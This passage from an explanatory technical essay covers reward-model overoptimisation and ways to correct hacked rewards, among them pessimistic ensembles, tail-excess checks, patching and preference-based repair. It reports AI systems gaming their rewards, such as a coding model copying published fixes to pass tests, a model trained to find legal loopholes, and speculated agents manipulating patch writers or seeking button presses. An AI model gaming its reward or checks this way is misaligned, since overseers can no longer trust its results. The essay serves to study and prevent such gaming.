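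The return can take a long time. In simulations with up to 512 draws, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear fall at every level of correlation between the two rewards. A milder heavy-tailed distribution produced only improvement, although in theory a fall must eventually follow there too. A curve that is still rising at the end of a test therefore doesn't show whether it will keep rising at larger values of n.

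Gaussian errors become dangerous when their spread depends on answer quality. If the reward model's errors vary most on bad answers, the highest scores come mostly from bad answers, as they do beyond the best-of-n crossover. In one of these simulations, where the true reward ranged from −1.73 to 1.73, the true reward of the selected answer fell by 1.94 between its peak and 512 draws, ending below that of random choice. In one failing case, the learned reward still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

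Kwa and colleagues found light tails in reward models and proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward keeps growing as the KL penalty weakens. In Gao's experiments, however, the true reward fell. The results may differ because, as Kwa and colleagues suggest, real errors are not independent of quality. The proof also requires error tails thinner than exponential. If the error is exponentially distributed and the true reward is Gaussian, the gain in true reward stays finite while the gain in learned reward grows without limit. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether towards good answers or overrated ones.

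### Scoring pessimistically

An ensemble can help here, because disagreement among its members marks doubtful answers. Engineers can use the lowest score that any member gives, or subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the average:

$$\hat r_{\text{low}}(y) = \min_i \hat r_i(y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat r_{\text{pess}}(y) = \bar r(y) - k\,s(y)$$

Here r̄ is the average score of answer y, s is the standard deviation across members and k sets the degree of pessimism. In experiments modelled on Gao's, this kind of scoring reduced overoptimisation and improved the policies, both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels wrong. The noisy condition matters because human raters often agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time.

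The subtraction removes only errors on which the members differ. Suppose a padded answer has a true reward of 1, but all five members overrate it by about 2, giving it an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. An unusual but better answer has a true reward of 2, and the members' scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The plain average ranks the padded answer first by 1 point. With k = 1, the scores become 2.7 and 0.5, and the lead grows to 2.2. Pessimism widens the lead because all the members were trained on padded answers, so their scores for the padded answer vary less.

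In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that language-model ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining several large models is far more expensive than fine-tuning one repeatedly, and the members still learn from the same raters, so an ensemble cannot correct a preference that every rater shares, such as a liking for confident answers.

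### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

A fixed reward model gets further out of date as the policy changes, so developers sometimes collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and refit it. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

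The last term is the benefit of refitting. The formula also implies that the highest attainable true reward grows in proportion to k, which can't continue indefinitely. The authors expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, and they did not test it with repeated rounds.

R2M, a method from Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updates the reward model throughout training without refitting all of it, which would be slow, or collecting new human labels, which cost money. The reward model receives the text of the answer along with the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts its next word. After each policy update, a short training step adjusts only the small part of the reward model that combines these inputs and produces the score. For each prompt, this step treats the highest-scoring answer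 as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores.

Adding R2M to a standard training method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for answer length. On a summarisation task, the gain was 6.3 points.

These are useful gains, but R2M's choice of training pairs limits what it can correct. If the reward model gives its highest score to a bad answer, the update labels that answer the winner and reinforces the error. Hidden states may help the reward model interpret unfamiliar answers, but they add no new evidence about what people want. R2M therefore addresses reward models that become outdated as the policy changes, and it shouldn't replace fresh labels where the ranking itself may be wrong.

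The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggests that, over repeated updates, a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. This is part of a broader hypothesis, but it is a reason to test an updated reward model against labels that neither it nor the policy has influenced.

### Why a rising success rate is not enough

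None of these limits removes the need to measure the true reward during training. The success rate alone is not enough, because some failures can do much more harm than others. In the drawer experiments of CriticHack, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Suppose a success is worth 1, achieving nothing is worth 0 and opening the wrong drawer is worth −c. The policy's average value then changes by 0.102 − 0.109c, so training made it worse if c exceeds about 0.94. For the policies trained on the simulator's measurement, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 8.7.

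Engineers need a separate count for each kind of failure, including a category for any that don't fit the others. The samples don't have to be very large. If a failure rate rises from 14% to 25%, the standard error of the 11-point difference is about 4 points with 200 attempts in each sample. With 50 attempts in each, it is about 8 points, and the rise could easily be mistaken for noise.

The measure of success must also be independent of the learned reward. Suitable measures include program tests hidden from the policy, labels from people who can check the facts, and a simulator's record of which drawer moved, if the reward model has no access to that record. A second reward model fitted to the same comparisons is a poor choice because it may overrate the same answers.

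With such a measure, it is possible to tell whether further optimisation is likely to help. In the reweighting formula, let t = 1/λ stand for the strength of optimisation. Differentiating the average true reward with respect to t gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R\,\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}(R,\hat r)$$

The true reward rises while the learned and true rewards have a positive covariance under the current policy, peaks when the covariance reaches zero, and falls when it turns negative. In Gans's example with three answers, the strong initial correlation falls to zero exactly where average quality peaks. A correlation measured only before training doesn't show when the peak will come, so engineers should measure it again at each checkpoint. They should compare answers to the same prompt and then average over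 prompts. Otherwise, the rewards can seem to agree just because easy prompts have both high scores and high success rates. Reinforcement learning doesn't follow this relationship exactly, so a covariance near zero is only an approximate sign that the true reward is near its peak.

### Checking the highest scores

Covariance is calculated over all of the policy's answers, but strong selection mostly picks from the highest-scoring ones. With best-of-n selection among 64 answers, about half of the chosen answers score in the top 1%. Gui and colleagues therefore propose checking the highest-scoring answers separately. Their *tail excess* is the average true reward of those answers minus the average over all answers. If it is negative, the answers that the reward model strongly favours are worse on average than answers chosen at random.

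They applied this check to public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 learned reward models on five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations, they compared the top four answers with the rest of the pool. The tail excess was negative in six cases, all on a test of Python programming. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest when it chose between two answers and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points when it chose among 32. Three others lowered correctness as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from. With 32 answers, InternLM2-7B lowered it by 17.1 points, Starling-7B by 16.5 and Nemotron-340B by 7.6. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so a reward model's size alone does not prevent this problem.

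They then used half the prompts to decide whether to cap the number of answers, and the other half to see whether the cap helped. Tail excess predicted where a cap would help with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. In this data, a reward model that failed at the top usually ranked poorly overall, so anyone with reliable accuracy figures for the task already had most of the warning. Tail excess adds information about how many answers are safe to choose from. On the six bad combinations, caps raised correctness by about 9 points compared with always choosing among 32. The spread of the scores, which requires no labels, was useless as a warning, with an AUROC of 0.355.

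The study selected answers from fixed policies and didn't follow a training run, so using tail excess during training is untested. A simple test would be to sample 32 answers to each of a few hundred prompts at each checkpoint, then have people label the four highest-scoring answers and four chosen at random. A reassuring result would apply only to selection among about 32 answers, because a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until selection is among about a thousand.

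If engineers measure 20 checkpoints and keep the one with the best result, that result is probably too high, for the same reason that the highest of many reward scores is probably too high. They should test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. They should also reserve at least one measure that they never use for training decisions, since a measure they consult often enough becomes another target. If the covariance or the tail excess turns negative and a second sample confirms it, the safest response is to return to the last checkpoint where both were clearly positive and inspect the highest-scoring failures before training further.

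## Correcting the reward after a bad outcome is found

When engineers find that a learned reward ranks a bad outcome first, the obvious repair is to subtract a penalty from that outcome's reward. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward model mistakes both the fire exit and an electrical cabinet for the shelf, because all three have a metal frame. The engineers subtract 31 from the reward for each bad outcome when they find it.

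| Crate ends up | True reward | Learned reward | After a penalty on the exit | After a further penalty on the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the fire exit | −20 | 11 | −20 | −20 |
| In front of the electrical cabinet | −15 | 10.6 | 10.6 | −20.4 |
| On the shelf | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On the floor beside it | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| At the dock | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After one penalty, the robot leaves the fire exit clear and blocks the cabinet instead, which raises the true reward only from −20 to −15. A larger penalty on the exit wouldn't have helped, because the cabinet would still outrank the shelf by 0.6. The shelf ranks first only after the cabinet gets a penalty too.

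Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a website about AI alignment, argues that engineers who penalise a bad outcome should expect the agent to switch to a similar one. The agent chose the original outcome because it scored highest, and similar outcomes probably score highly too, so the best remaining choice may be the most similar one that the penalty misses. In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and it plans to give people heroin. When they penalise that, it switches to cocaine. Further penalties lead it to a new drug that isn't on the list, then to paying people to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for the drug. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes capable of something new.

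### When the argument applies

Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to recur. The agent must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list every relevant outcome similar to the bad one, and the agent must lack an exact definition of what people value.

Any agent that training pushes towards a higher learned reward is searching in this sense. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested what such a search does when each loophole it finds is patched. They took 32 real sets of rules, such as American drug-patent law, and removed amendments that had closed loopholes. They then trained a language model to write plans that scored well under the older rules in a simulation. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, a language model wrote a patch against it, and later plans that broke any patch earned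 nothing. The trained model found loopholes matching 61% of the missing amendments, compared with 54% for an untrained copy that sampled the same number of plans with no patches, and 43% for an untrained copy that saw its own growing list of patches.

Whether the domain is rich depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays the same role. The robot with five end states is just as easy to check. Liu and colleagues also built 40 simpler environments around planted loopholes, where discoveries levelled off early. When they extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real sets of rules, scores peaked early but the model kept finding new loopholes. Many patches banned the visible form of a plan but not its mechanism, so later plans obeyed the patch and exploited the same gap. Multiplying the penalties in the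 scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. The simulator greatly simplifies how institutions work, and a language model judged which loopholes matched, although it agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 pairs.

A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need to ban bad moves one at a time. A learned reward never has such a definition. Even an exact definition doesn't remove the errors in a value function learned from experience, as the ring attacks on the Go program KataGo showed. Arbital acknowledges this with the example of an early chess program that keeps throwing away its queen on the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, the program may throw away its queen on the left edge for the same reason.

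### When the penalties come to an end

If each penalty covers one outcome and no new outcomes appear, correcting the reward takes one penalty for each bad outcome that outranks the best good one, or two penalties in the warehouse.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a Xiaomi language model to repair software. The model sometimes found the published fix and copied it, which passed the tests without showing that it could make the repair. The developers had a separate agent search the training environments for leaks and other weaknesses, and continued until it found no successful exploit in any of them. This is good evidence that patching can be completed for a fixed set of tasks, though a more capable model might find a leak that the agent missed.

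A single penalty can also cover a whole class of bad outcomes. Penalising a crate in front of any safety equipment would have dealt with both the exit and the cabinet. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, applied a flat penalty whenever hacking by a language model with 7 billion parameters was detected during training. The penalty brought hacking below 20% and preserved the model's performance on the real task. A larger penalty also reduced hacking on programming tests outside the training task, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. But the method requires some access to the true reward, or to a record of which answers were hacks, during training. Without either, engineers must train another evaluator to detect hacks.

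Patching doesn't end if new options keep appearing. Suppose the robot gets a longer arm that makes 1,000 new end states possible, and each has a 0.5% chance of being bad and outranking the shelf. The designers should expect to need five more penalties, and the chance that they need none is about 0.7%. Another upgrade would start the process again. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the usual pattern, in which each fix is followed by new forms of gaming in areas that nobody was monitoring.

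### Would anyone build such a system?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning rewards from human preferences, replied in the comments on Arbital. He agreed with most of the argument but thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise X and rule out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He argued that if people can't explicitly define what they want, they have to build a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined. He therefore saw the problem as a reason to reject a whole approach to design, and expected reasonable researchers to be working on others.

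Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that the real disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options, and he expected that they would. Christiano had proposed approval agents, which choose the actions a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these too would turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the design in detail.

Christiano's reply has turned out to be a poor forecast of what people would build. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the common practice in reinforcement learning as trial and error, in which a designer trains an agent, sees what it does wrong and edits the reward by hand. His reply holds up better as advice, and Wang and colleagues likewise urge developers to move beyond ad hoc patches. Yudkowsky's point still applies when the reward is learned, because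 training still searches for whatever the fitted function scores highest. Limiting the optimisation, as with a KL penalty or early stopping, comes closer to what Christiano recommended.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a different use for patches, which is to have the agent learn what they have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners add a patch that forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and after that a red one. Given the whole list of patches, the robot could learn that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hopes that a more varied list, including patches against vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings, might teach a robot not to imprison small children. He leaves open whether enough examples would achieve this, and whether the robot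 might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to fit smooth, simple functions before complicated ones. A rule against breaking any vase is simpler than a list of forbidden colours, so a network should learn it first. Another pointed out that this argument works only if the intended rule is the simpler one. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be that reward comes from the button, and an agent that learned this rule would try to get the button pressed.

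*Countdown-Code* offers some support for the optimistic view, since its penalty reduced hacking even on tests the penalty didn't cover. But a list of patches has another weakness because it contains only prohibitions. The warehouse patches fit both "keep crates away from safety equipment" and "keep crates away from metal frames", and the second rule would rule out the shelf. The robot can't learn which rule is right from more prohibitions of the same kind, so it also needs examples of good outcomes that resemble the bad ones.

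### Permitting only what is known to be good

The preferred approach on Arbital is for designers to allow only categories they have actively approved, instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden ones. The robot would be permitted to put crates only on the shelf, on the floor or at the dock, even if a longer arm let it reach other places.

The cost is that the robot also loses good options that nobody has approved. Suppose a new end state ranks first under the learned reward. If the score is right, its true reward is 12, which is 2 better than the shelf. If the score is wrong, the outcome is as bad as a blocked fire exit, 30 worse than the shelf. With a probability q of the bad case, allowing the new option is worthwhile only if

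$$2(1-q) > 30q$$

so q must be below 1/16, or about 6%. Options at the top of a learned ranking are disproportionately overrated, so engineers would often need to inspect one before they could be that confident. When a mistake costs less or a discovery gains more, the restriction is harder to justify. If the possible gain and loss were equal, a probability of error just under one half would be acceptable.

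A permitted category also requires a way to identify what belongs to it. If a camera system is used to identify the shelf, it may accept the fire exit for the same reason that the exit got a high reward. A fixed list of shelf coordinates would avoid this, but few tasks allow one that exact. Pessimistic offline training, which Li and colleagues studied, works like a permitted list taken from recordings, so it restricts the agent safely only if the recordings show acceptable behaviour.

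### Repairing a reward with targeted comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps a flawed reward and learns a correction to it. A designer supplies a hand-written reward r̂₀ and a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. The corrected reward is r̂₀ + g, where g is a neural network that starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

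1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. Collect k runs from that policy and k from the reference policy.
3. Ask for a preference on each of the k² pairs that contain one run of each kind.
4. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

Step 1 finds the behaviour that the current reward overrates, so the comparisons concern the errors the agent is exploiting. The paper proves that, for one simple family of environments with n possible actions, a single comparison is enough to repair the reward, whereas choosing pairs at random takes n/2 comparisons on average.

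The loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. Let D⁺ be the pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly and D⁻ the pairs that it gets wrong, and let g(τ) be the total correction along a run τ, with discounting. Leaving out ties, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_0+g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2$$

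The λ₁ term discourages changes to the rewards of runs that are already ranked correctly. The λ₂ term discourages changes to the reward of the better run in a misranked pair, so lowering the worse run's reward fits the preference with the smallest penalty. In the warehouse, suppose a rater prefers a crate on the floor, with a score of 8, to one at the fire exit, with a score of 11. Raising the floor's score to 12 would satisfy that preference but rank the floor above the shelf, whereas lowering the exit's score to 7 would keep the shelf first. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, because the assumption that the original reward's errors are overestimates may be false.

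The paper tested the method on four simulated tasks with rewards that were known to cause reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the agent did | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Stayed at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Controlling self-driving cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocked the slip road so that no one could join | 361 |
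| Giving insulin to a patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when few people were infected | 6,241 |

A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some noise. Many of the pairs share a run, since the 361 comparisons in a round of the tomato task involve only 38 runs.

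After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better policies than rewards learned from scratch on every task except traffic, where the two were about equal. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative. With nine training runs per method, repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on three tasks, and no alternative was significantly better than repair after the first round of comparisons.

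In the tomato task, the reward learned from scratch after 1,800 comparisons gave points for entering any square with a tomato, because runs that visited more tomatoes had always been preferred. The agent therefore stayed with one tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit. Another alternative learned a correction to the hand-written reward but chose its pairs only from the current policy's own runs. Those runs all headed for the sprinkler, so it learned to value the tomatoes along that route but learned nothing about the rest of the grid. A reference policy prevents this by supplying contrasting behaviour, and even a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the realistic ones.

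These results are evidence against the strongest version of the argument about unblocked strategies. Engineers can correct a reward round by round and finish with a good policy, even in tasks with hundreds of continuous inputs. One likely reason is that a correction changes the reward of everything the network treats as similar, whereas many of the written patches in Liu and colleagues' study banned only specific wording.

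The experiments didn't test what happens when new options keep appearing, because each task had the same possible actions in every round. The raters were also simulated. In the tomato task, performance fell when they labelled a pair correctly 75% of the time instead of 90%. Repair also failed in that task when the starting reward was a random network with no information about the task.

Repair can also stop too soon. Suppose the hand-written reward gives the shelf only 7 and the floor 8, and the reference policy leaves crates at the dock. Once the fire exit's score is low enough, the trained policy puts crates on the floor. Every comparison then confirms that the floor beats the dock, and nothing leads the method to try the shelf. The paper gives a similar abstract example. If returns are linear in known features, a version of the method with an extra rule for exploring uncertain policies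 is guaranteed to have an average regret per round that shrinks towards zero. The experiments did not use that rule because it is impractical for complex rewards.

### A procedure for correcting the reward

Before changing the reward, engineers should check whether it is at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rules reward the wrong behaviour from cases where the agent exploits a bug in its environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. If the robot gets a high score because the simulator lets crates pass through walls, the simulator needs fixing.

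If the reward is at fault, engineers next look for the feature that earned the undeserved score. They can change one detail of the recorded outcome at a time and rescore it. If the blocked exit scores 11, but only 2 after they edit out the door frame, the frame explains most of the score. Re-rendering the drawer scenes with the other objects put back used the same idea. Meanwhile, the agent can stay under a temporary penalty.

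They should then collect comparisons on near neighbours of the bad outcome. For the blocked exit, these would include:

- other framed objects that must stay clear, such as the cabinet;
- exits with unfamiliar frames;
- a crate safely to one side of the exit;
- crates on the correct shelf, seen from odd angles.

Comparing each of these neighbouring outcomes with a crate on the floor shows whether the reward ranks it correctly against an acceptable outcome. An agent rewarded for finding exploits, like the one used for MiMo, can suggest neighbours that people overlook. Keeping one whole kind of neighbour out of the training data provides a useful test of the refitted reward. If the reward was trained without clips of a blocked cabinet but still ranks that outcome below a crate on the floor, it has probably learned more than a list of forbidden places.

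Engineers should refit the reward to the old and new comparisons together, then check that the shelf has kept its place in the ranking. They should reweight any remaining penalty, then run the ranking and coverage tests. After that, they should train a new agent on the frozen reward.

It also helps to record how many new bad outcomes are found in each round. If the count doesn't fall over several rounds of equally thorough searching, more corrections probably won't be enough, and it is safer to restrict the agent to permitted outcomes or optimise it less. If the count reaches zero, the result applies only to the options the agent had at the time, so the tests need repeating when the agent gains a new tool or moves to a different warehouse.
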